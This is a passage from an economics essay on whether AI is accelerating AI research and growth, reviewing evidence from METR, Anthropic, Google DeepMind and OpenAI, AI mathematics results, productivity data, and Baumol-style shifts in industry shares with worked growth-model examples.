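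The choice of σ matters less here. Tadepalli took his value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's *GATE* model because nobody has estimated σ between AI and human researchers. Even at σ = 0, his other inputs would give capability returns of 1.35.

The efficiency estimate is more precarious because it is so close to 1, and the four rates behind it differ widely. Half the weight goes to how fast the cost of running openly available models falls for a fixed score on a science test. That rate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. Another rate, with a sixth of the weight, counts only improvements that work equally well in models of every size, and it would give 0.1. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulations accelerate, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the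 fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Tadepalli's central estimate also depends on counting only staff as research input. If computing power for experiments is included, research input has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. That change alone would make progress slow down instead of accelerating.

The model's most important omission is that it otherwise leaves out computing power for experiments, including only the chips that run AI researchers. If full-scale experiments are essential and their number can't grow, progress won't keep accelerating even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. His 49% figure therefore applies only if laboratories can find ways around that limit. The model also leaves out computing power for training, as well as the possibility that rising revenue pays for more chips and so helps relieve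 the shortage.

AI may also help with only some parts of building a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this could produce a temporary spurt. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half. Overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further progress on the same process adds almost nothing. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where testing an improvement takes few resources, such as in making an existing model run faster, and less in designing a new kind of model.

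Other omissions might make Tadepalli's results too pessimistic. The model would treat an AI system that was much better than any person at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that one task, although good choices could make every experiment more valuable. The model also assumes that people always keep some share of the work. If AI took over all of it, the capability condition would no longer matter, and the efficiency condition would become the last section's test of whether β/λ for software is below 1.

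## Whether AI is speeding up research and growth yet

The estimates of β, λ and σ in the last two sections are based mostly on research that people did with little help from AI. If AI has begun to change the pace of research, the effect should appear first at AI companies, whose staff use the newest models before anyone else and do nearly all their work on computers. New evidence from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeared in the autumn of 2026, and it is mixed.

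### Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

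METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also relies partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from the public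 models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

A faster-rising index doesn't show that AI caused the rise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

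*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, suggests a rival explanation, that Anthropic's speed-up comes from large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, so they may be going through the same change a year later.

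This fits the public data well, including the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A one-time improvement in training methods would leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, while a feedback loop could make the line bend upwards. One year of scores is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

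Anthropic is cautious about what it has already observed. Its safety policy sets a threshold that it meets once it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

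### What a doubling implies about research input

Cotra explains why AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the overall pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole speed-up. It must advance three times as fast if it normally supplies half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.
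2. Software research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If σ = 1 and the two have equal weight, research input depends on the square root of labour. AI must therefore have multiplied labour by between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing. After several months, Cotra puts it at roughly tenfold.

She means that each researcher gets through ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate one another's work. The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff informally report, but their reports are weak support because people can't observe how fast they would have worked without AI.

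The third step follows from the idea production function and can be roughly checked against the OpenAI growth rates given earlier. Computing power grew 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. If computing power and staff have equal weights, research input grew 2.9-fold a year. To keep software progress at twice its old pace, the logarithmic growth rate of research input must also double. If hiring and computing power grow only as before, AI has to supply the rest. With λ = 1, a fourfold boost to labour is enough at first, but the boost then has to grow about 8.5-fold a year, reaching tenfold after five months. If it stayed at fourfold, half of the speed-up would be gone within five months.

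Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year. Unless its research is very different from OpenAI's, either AI's help has been growing quickly or something else has caused much of the speed-up.

The finding is also evidence about whether scarce chips will hold back AI research. In the last section's example, σ was 0.5 and computing power made up two thirds of research costs, which limited the speed-up to 1.5 times. With the same costs, a twofold speed-up would require a σ of at least 0.63, and a threefold one at least 0.73. If AI has made software progress two or three times as fast, either researchers and computing power substitute for each other more easily than the lowest estimates suggest, or AI has helped laboratories learn more from each experiment. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted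 the analysis behind this.

These calculations all assume that the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. Training may have become better suited to tasks with clear answers, which make up most of the index. If so, a smaller gain in effective compute would produce the same rise in the index, and the implied boost to researchers would also be smaller.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, although it was automating some components, according to its October safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above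 the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

A weak-links model would predict this. Writing code can become almost effortless without speeding up research much, if people still choose the experiments and wait for the results. The result doesn't contradict METR's finding, since the two companies may use AI differently and certainly measure its effects differently.

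A few weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes an interview, published on 29 November, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Things may have changed since October, but he gave no figures. More frequent releases are also poor evidence of faster progress, because a company can spread the same improvement over more models. The October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes a new measurement.

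### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to set shared safety limits.

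All the models were tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which was not in their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of one) was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. For the model with a loss of about 0.76, it was equivalent to a choice among about 2.1.

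Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

But OpenAI's models didn't improve seven times as fast, because loss doesn't measure anything they learn after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. The two had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss also hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares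 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. The old rate of improvement in loss is therefore unusually low, which makes the new rate look more dramatic.

The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Toby Ord, who wrote about limits on the speed of self-improvement, worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, but Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

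Even if the break is real, AI may have had little to do with it. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, one model gained the benefit of two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president had described the model in similar terms. The average rate of progress across the delay gives this account some support. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the rate since February. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

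Broader capability indices don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, so better prediction of single tokens needn't bring an equal gain on long tasks. METR published the hypothesis on 5 December in a research note that it had reviewed less than its usual reports.

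OpenAI's data are good evidence that pretraining has improved quickly, which suggests that "ideas" in this narrow sense are accumulating faster. The evidence that AI produced those ideas is much weaker, because OpenAI didn't publish how much research input went into the improvements.

### Mathematics and computer science

Benjamin Jones's model of research budgets predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields where nearly all the work is thinking. Mathematics is the clearest example, and the results of autumn 2026 support his prediction.

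On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how fast anyone can multiply large matrices, the grids of numbers used in much of scientific computing and AI. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. A week later Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude with a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, an old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

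People still did some of the work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited AI with the main ideas of their new algorithm for another long-standing problem, finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Their role was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas. Proof checkers can take over some of this work, so verification is less of a bottleneck in mathematics than in any laboratory.

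These results show that machines can do the central tasks of research in at least one field, which makes a high f (the share of research tasks that machines do) realistic there. They are much weaker evidence about β. Famous open problems have built up over decades, and a new kind of researcher may solve many of them quickly because nobody had tried its methods before, then slow down as the remaining problems get harder. A burst of solved problems is therefore compatible with either a level effect or a lasting acceleration.

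Their effect on productivity could also be small. Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations needed to multiply 10,000-by-10,000 matrices to about a third, but only if everything else stays equal. Such formulas leave out constant factors, which were so large in earlier record-setting methods that practical software used simpler algorithms. The proof that no method can beat 2.25 doesn't speed up any computation, though it may save researchers from continuing to look for a better method. Nobody sells anything that depends on the invariant subspace problem. All of these results would count as major discoveries in mathematics, but they might not raise TFP, the A in the growth models.

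### Laboratory science and medicine

In biology and medicine, AI's predictions still have to pass tests on physical samples and on patients. AlphaFold, which has the longest record, shifted basic research towards proteins whose structure had been unknown and led specialist laboratories to hire more biologists to check its predictions. Neither finding shows how many more treatments will result.

Drug development shows how long that last step can take. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat scarring of the lungs, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of testing before approval. In its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to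 four years if things go well.

Suppose a drug takes ten years from first idea to approval, and AI cuts the four years spent on discovery to zero. The process then takes six years, so it is 1.67 times as fast, and further improvements in AI for discovery can't shorten it any more. AI might help more by choosing better candidates. If 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed and AI raises that to 15%, the same number of drugs entering trials yields 50% more approvals. Only completed trials can show whether this is happening, and a single drug reaching Phase 3 isn't enough to establish a success rate.

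Evidence on scientists' output is more plentiful but hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics narrows. This doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools. Papers are also a poor measure of A. If AI makes papers easier to write, their number can rise without any increase in useful knowledge.

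The study that seemed to solve these problems turned out to be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, described a large company that gave an AI tool to its materials scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Economists welcomed the paper because it appeared to trace AI's effect from ideas to products. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its numbers are therefore unsuitable for calibrating growth models, and good evidence on this question is still scarce.

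### The wider economy

US productivity data show no clear sign of an AI-driven acceleration. Labour productivity grew by about 1.8% a year between 2019 and late 2025, almost the same as the 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The period since 2019 includes only the early spread of capable AI, so a more recent effect is still possible.

Any recent effect of AI on productivity growth would be hard to detect. Quarterly figures swing widely. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics initially reported a fall in the first quarter and annualised growth of 4.9% in the third, and AI didn't change enough in six months to explain the difference. Annual figures are steadier but still noisy. If yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, a lasting rise of one point takes about six years to detect at the usual level of confidence, and a rise of half a point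 takes 25 years.

The gain from faster research could be smaller still at first. Suppose AI doubled the productivity of a tenth of all research overnight, and that tenth had supplied a tenth of technological progress. With TFP growing at 1% a year, growth would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, and the increase would then slowly fade. Even if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the effect could take years to become visible in national accounts.

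The data-centre boom is large enough to show up in economic data, but it reflects spending on AI rather than AI's effect on research or productivity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase is roughly 1% of US GDP, but it doesn't add a full percentage point to growth because some of the money goes to data centres abroad and some buys imported equipment. When an American company installs an imported server, statisticians add it to investment and subtract it as an import, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged.

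The domestic part, such as construction, raises GDP straight away, even if nobody ever uses the finished building. It can also raise labour productivity later by giving workers more equipment. It raises TFP only if the economy gets more out of the new capital than its cost would suggest. Rapid GDP growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence for the idea-producing loop, though the spending supplies the computing power the loop would need.

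TFP is also an imperfect measure of AI's effects. If employees spend months reorganising their work around AI, their hours count as input, but the better procedures they create mostly don't count as output, so measured productivity can fall at first and overstate the gains later. A free chatbot that helps people at home adds almost nothing to GDP. An AI-designed drug adds nothing to sales until regulators approve it, and a better production method adds little until firms have rebuilt their plants to use it.

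## Which industries would grow and which would shrink

Task-level studies give a first idea of where AI's gains would fall. In Anthropic's analysis of 100,000 Claude conversations, software developers account for 19% of the total gain in US labour productivity, followed by general and operations managers (about 6%), market research and marketing specialists (5%), customer service staff (4%) and secondary school teachers (3%). Restaurants, construction, retail and health care delivery add little, mostly because few of their tasks turned up in the conversations.

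These figures show which work would get cheaper, but an industry doesn't always grow when its work gets cheaper. Farming became much more productive in the 20th century and shrank as a share of the economy.

Something similar happens inside each job. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. If AI makes both five times as fast, the other tasks grow from 62% of programmers' time to 89%. Anthropic saw no meaningful use of Claude to supervise engineers or coordinate the installation of systems, so such tasks would fill more of the week. Teachers already use AI to plan lessons, but they still have to keep order in the classroom themselves.

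Official data don't yet show AI widening the differences in productivity growth between industries. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), sorts US industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Labour productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services), but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. A widening gap in growth rates would be early evidence of an effect from AI.

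The task-level studies keep products and industry shares fixed, so they can't show how spending would respond. Estimating this response requires a model in which the shares can change.

### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did when the music was new. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other work. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to goods that factories make with less and less labour. If people keep buying both, spending and workers shift towards the activity whose productivity improves more slowly, a pattern known as the Baumol effect.

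The size of the shift follows from the task model's output formula, with industries in place of tasks:

Y = (α₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y_j is the output of industry j, α_j is the weight of its product in what people buy, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one industry's product with another's.

1. In a competitive market, the price of a product equals what one more unit adds to total output. Differentiating the formula gives price_j = α_j × (Y_j/Y)^(−1/σ).
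2. An industry's share of spending is its price times its quantity, divided by the total, or price_j × Y_j/Y.
3. Putting the first expression into the second gives

s_j = α_j × (Y_j/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1. If an industry has 10% of spending and its output grows tenfold relative to the total, its price falls to a hundredth of its earlier level and its share of spending falls to 1%. With σ = 2, the price falls only to about a third, and the share rises to 32%.

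When σ is below 1, a tenfold rise in an industry's productivity reduces its share of spending less than a tenfold rise in its output would, because some of its workers leave. If all industries pay the same wages, an industry's relative price falls in proportion to the rise in its relative productivity. Spending on its output, relative to spending on everything else, is then multiplied by the relative productivity gain raised to the power σ−1. Each case in the table starts from a 10% share.

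| σ | Share after output grows tenfold relative to the total | Share after productivity grows tenfold relative to other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 32% | 53% |

In the second row, the more productive industry loses about two thirds of its share of spending and of workers, but its output relative to other industries still roughly triples.

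The right σ depends on how broadly one defines an industry. Food is a poor substitute for health care, but recordings have replaced many live concerts. An industry can therefore lose share while the most improved product within it gains.

### Computers and software

Computers are the usual historical example. Jones shows that income from computers has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% of US value added since 1985. He argues that rapidly falling prices outweighed the spread of computers throughout the economy.

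If σ is below 1, the formula predicts that the share will fall, but much more steeply than that range allows. Suppose computing started with a share of 4.3% and grew a hundredfold relative to total output. With σ = 0.5 and nothing else changed, its share would drop to 0.04%. If it fell only to 3.0%, people might have found new uses for computers, raising α about 70-fold, or σ for computing might be about 0.93, close to the value of 1 at which shares stay constant. Data on the share alone can't show which explanation is right. Jones and Tonetti's account favours new uses, since in their model machines keep taking over tasks from people.

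Software and research have come to make up a larger share of the US economy. *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2025) divides the economy into five sectors. One sector, intellectual property products, consists mainly of software, research and development, and technical and professional services. Its share of GDP rose from 4.3% in 1947 to 12.7% in 2018, while the share of durable goods such as vehicles and machinery fell from 14.2% to 6.3%.

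Both sectors, like construction, mostly supply other businesses. The three together made up 22.6% of GDP in both 1947 and 2018, so firms replaced machinery with software and expertise almost one for one.

Foerster and colleagues estimate that the σ between these two kinds of input ranges from 0.69 to 2.03, depending on who is buying and for what purpose. The margins of error are wide, but a σ above 1 is plausible here, unlike for the economy as a whole. They attribute most of software's rise to firms getting more out of each unit of software and research, relative to machinery, than they used to. But they infer this improvement from the part of the shift that relative prices can't explain, so it is closer to a measurement of the shift than to a cause. About half of the decline in durable goods came from trade, as the United States turned from an exporter of them into an importer.

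Task-level studies find the largest gains from AI in software and professional services. If σ is below 1, the formula implies that these industries would shrink as their work gets cheaper, but their history suggests they would grow.

### Richer people buy different things

Shares change with income as well as prices. As people get richer, they spend a smaller part of their income on food and clothing and a larger part on health, education and travel. Foerster and colleagues model this with a parameter for how strongly demand responds to income, which is 1 for nondurable goods (such as food and clothing) and 1.65 for services. Their σ between the two is 0.26.

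With these values, halving the price of nondurable goods relative to services raises the ratio of spending on services to spending on nondurables by two thirds. Doubling people's real consumption raises that ratio by about a quarter, even if relative prices stay the same. Because incomes have grown a great deal, the two effects have contributed about equally to the shift in American consumer spending from nondurable goods to services since the Second World War.

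AI could make the price and income effects work in opposite directions. If it halved the price of services relative to nondurable goods, total consumption would have to rise more than fivefold before services regained their old share of spending. A large rise in service productivity would therefore probably reduce that share, even in a much richer country. If AI instead changed services such as nursing and teaching very little, both effects would raise the share.

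Foerster and colleagues forecast industry shares in two ways. They extend the statistical trends in the shares, and they also forecast productivity, tastes and trade, then use a model of the economy to calculate the resulting shares. Each forecast range has a two-in-three chance of containing the actual share.

| Sector | Share of GDP, 1947 | Share, 2018 | Change by 2038, from trends (points) | Change by 2038, from model (points) |
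|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 53.3% | 68.2% | +0.9 (−1.1 to 2.5) | +1.2 (0.1 to 2.2) |
| Software, research and professional services | 4.3% | 12.7% | +3.5 (2.3 to 4.5) | +1.5 (0.6 to 2.4) |
| Nondurable goods | 24.0% | 9.2% | −2.6 (−3.6 to −1.4) | −1.3 (−2.0 to −0.6) |
| Durable goods | 14.2% | 6.3% | −1.5 (−2.4 to −0.3) | −1.4 (−2.1 to −0.8) |
| Construction | 4.1% | 3.6% | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.7) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.1) |

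In both methods, the old trends continue at a slower pace. Part of the slowdown in the first method is mechanical, because a sector that already has a small share can't keep losing several percentage points every 20 years. The model's ranges are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about σ and the other fixed parameters.

The data end in 2018, so these forecasts are best read as describing an economy without modern AI. The model also shows which inputs AI would have to change to alter them. Productivity trends account for 0.7 of the 1.2 points that services gain, partly through relative prices and partly through higher incomes. If AI raised productivity in services as fast as in nondurable goods, the price effect would disappear but the income effect would remain. Nearly all of software's gain comes from firms continuing to get more out of it.

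### Research moves between industries

The model so far takes each industry's rate of improvement as given. But firms choose what to research, and the Baumol effect changes which research is profitable. *The Structural Transformation of Innovation* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2025) uses patents going back to the 1850s to show that innovation moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Farming and heating was the field with the most highly cited US patents until 1876. Engineering parts, chemistry, measuring instruments and medicine then led in turn, and computing has led since the mid-1990s.

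Their model is semi-endogenous, with a separate stock of knowledge for each sector. As set out in undated slides, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, in *Structural Change in Innovation*, use the rule

dK_j/dt = Γ_j × Z_j^0.4 × S_j^b_j

- K_j is the sector's knowledge, and Γ_j is a constant.
- Z_j is the number of its researchers. The exponent of 0.4 has the same role as λ in earlier sections.
- S_j is all the knowledge the sector can draw on, including other sectors' ideas.
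- b_j measures how much that knowledge helps. It is 0.87 in farming, 0.69 in manufacturing and 0.45 in services.

Inventors direct research to where it is most profitable, and profits rise with sales. An invention that improves services therefore earns more when people spend more on services, either because they have become richer or because productivity in services has lagged. With the slides' σ of 0.5, if manufacturing's knowledge doubles relative to that of services, spending on services rises by 41% relative to spending on manufacturing. Inventors then do more research on services, which speeds up productivity growth there. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such correction, because it has a single stock of ideas that improves the whole economy.

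Comin and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that the Baumol effect will barely reduce future productivity growth, which may even recover as services become more innovative. In the slides, by contrast, productivity growth slows, long-run growth is about 0.9% a year, and productivity keeps growing about half a percentage point a year more slowly in services than in manufacturing. Part of the slides' calibration is described as preliminary, so the paper deserves more weight, but the difference suggests that the forecast is sensitive to how the model is fitted.

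Patents are also a weak measure of progress in services, where a better way to run a hospital ward may never be patented. And services depend heavily on ideas from other industries, with 69% of the citations in their patents going to manufacturing.

Other researchers expect a smaller Baumol effect for a different reason. They think households will switch to other services as the ones that improve slowly get more expensive, which will keep the slow ones from taking over the economy. CEPR, a European network of economists, published a forecast that the effect will reduce productivity growth less than half as much over the next 60 years as it has since the Second World War. Duernecker expects the effect to fade quickly in the United States but to remain sizeable in Europe, where slow-improving services have expanded more.

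None of these forecasts includes AI doing the research. AI systems that do research could presumably move from chip design to hospital logistics faster than people who need years of training, which would strengthen the correction. The correction would still be weak in industries where progress depends on slow physical trials.

### Products that don't exist yet

Software barely existed in 1947, so a forecast based on that year's list of products would have missed much of what happened next. Today's models that use a fixed list of products have the same problem.

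Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. They do this because every task is essential in their formula, so adding one could reduce output, which would be an odd result of an invention. They also explored a version in which new goods bring new tasks, and found that it made many of the same predictions but was much more complicated.

Leaving out new products may be a reasonable simplification for total growth, but it matters more for industry shares. If AI helps to create a product that takes 5% of all spending, existing industries share the other 95%. The new product might also use a lot of software, or need a lot of care from people, which would raise the share of an industry that would shrink under the old formula. Nobody can calibrate α for something that hasn't been invented. The 70-fold rise in the computer example suggests how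 much new uses might matter.

### Data centres, chips and power

For now, AI hardware is taking a growing share of the economy. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centres, their hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the earlier figure of 0.7%. The number is approximate because Epoch AI counts computer spending only where it exceeds the 2015–2022 trend and estimates networking from company reports.

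Other counts differ mainly in what they include. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, compares the capital spending of the largest cloud companies with US GDP, although some of that spending is outside the US. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, adds up all US investment in data centres, computers and software, including much that has nothing to do with AI.

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
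|---|---|
| AI data centres, hardware and networking, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1.4% |
| Largest cloud companies, 2019 (Slok) | 0.3% |
| Largest cloud companies, 2025 (Slok) | 1.4% |
| Largest cloud companies, expected each year 2027–29 (Slok) | about 3% |
| All data centres, computers and software (Apricitas) | about 3.5% |
| Telecom boom at its peak, 2000 (Slok) | 1.2% |
| Housing boom at its peak, 2005 (Slok) | 6.6% |

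Very little of this spending goes on buildings. Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* puts the total at just over $2.4 billion for January 2026, about 0.1% of GDP at an annual rate. Soto and colleagues also include power facilities in their measure of the AI buildout, but software and computers made the largest contributions to growth from 2025 to early 2026.

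The boom continued into the autumn. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, software at 9.6% and research and development at 7.5%, while housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). The government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). According to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), written when the estimate was still 3.4%, AI's net contribution was smaller than the investment figures suggest because so much of the equipment was imported. The biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, the goods firms had produced but not yet sold.

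Chips are currently a weak link. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, a higher price raises a good's share of spending. Part of the boom therefore reflects rising prices, the opposite of the usual Baumol case, in which falling prices shrink an industry's share.

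Baker notes that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. AI is one cause, but high mortgage rates are also holding back housing.

Hardware's share of GDP could fall later even if AI succeeds. Suppose the country's AI hardware is worth 2% of GDP and a quarter of it wears out each year. While the hardware's value grows by 50% a year, firms have to invest 2% × (0.50 + 0.25), or 1.5% of GDP. Once that value grows by 5% a year, in step with the economy, they need to invest 2% × (0.05 + 0.25), or 0.6%. Investment as a share of GDP falls by more than half without anyone using less computing. If chips then start getting cheaper again and σ is below 1, the share falls further.

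The share would keep rising if AI took over new tasks fast enough to outweigh these effects. For example, Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth would require payments for AI to equal about 8% of national income. Current spending figures are consistent with either path.

### How shifting shares change measured growth

Official growth is roughly an average of the industries' growth rates, weighted by their current shares:

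GDP growth = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + …

If the fastest-growing industries lose share of the economy, total growth slows even if no industry does. For example, an economy might have two equal industries and a constant number of workers, who can move freely between them. Productivity grows 10% a year in one industry and not at all in the other. The growth column shows growth in output per worker.

| Years | Fast industry's share, σ = 0.5 | Growth, σ = 0.5 | Fast industry's share, σ = 2 | Growth, σ = 2 |
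|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 38% | 3.8% | 72% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 28% | 2.8% | 87% | 8.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.8% | 99% | 9.9% |

With σ = 0.5, growth fades towards zero, but the economy is 3.4 times as large after 50 years and eventually four times as large. A low growth rate at the end therefore doesn't mean the technology achieved little.

The measured gain also depends on which prices statisticians use. By year 50, the fast industry's output is about 20 times its starting level, and the other industry's is 1.8 times. Measured at the first year's prices, the economy would have grown almost elevenfold. American statisticians update the price weights over time, which gives the 3.4-fold increase.

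In this example the lower number is the better guide to living standards, because the twentieth unit of the abundant product is worth much less to people than the first. It matches living standards exactly only if tastes are the same at every income and the list of products is fixed. If AI brings new products or much higher incomes, no single growth rate will fully measure the gain.

### Which predictions depend on the model

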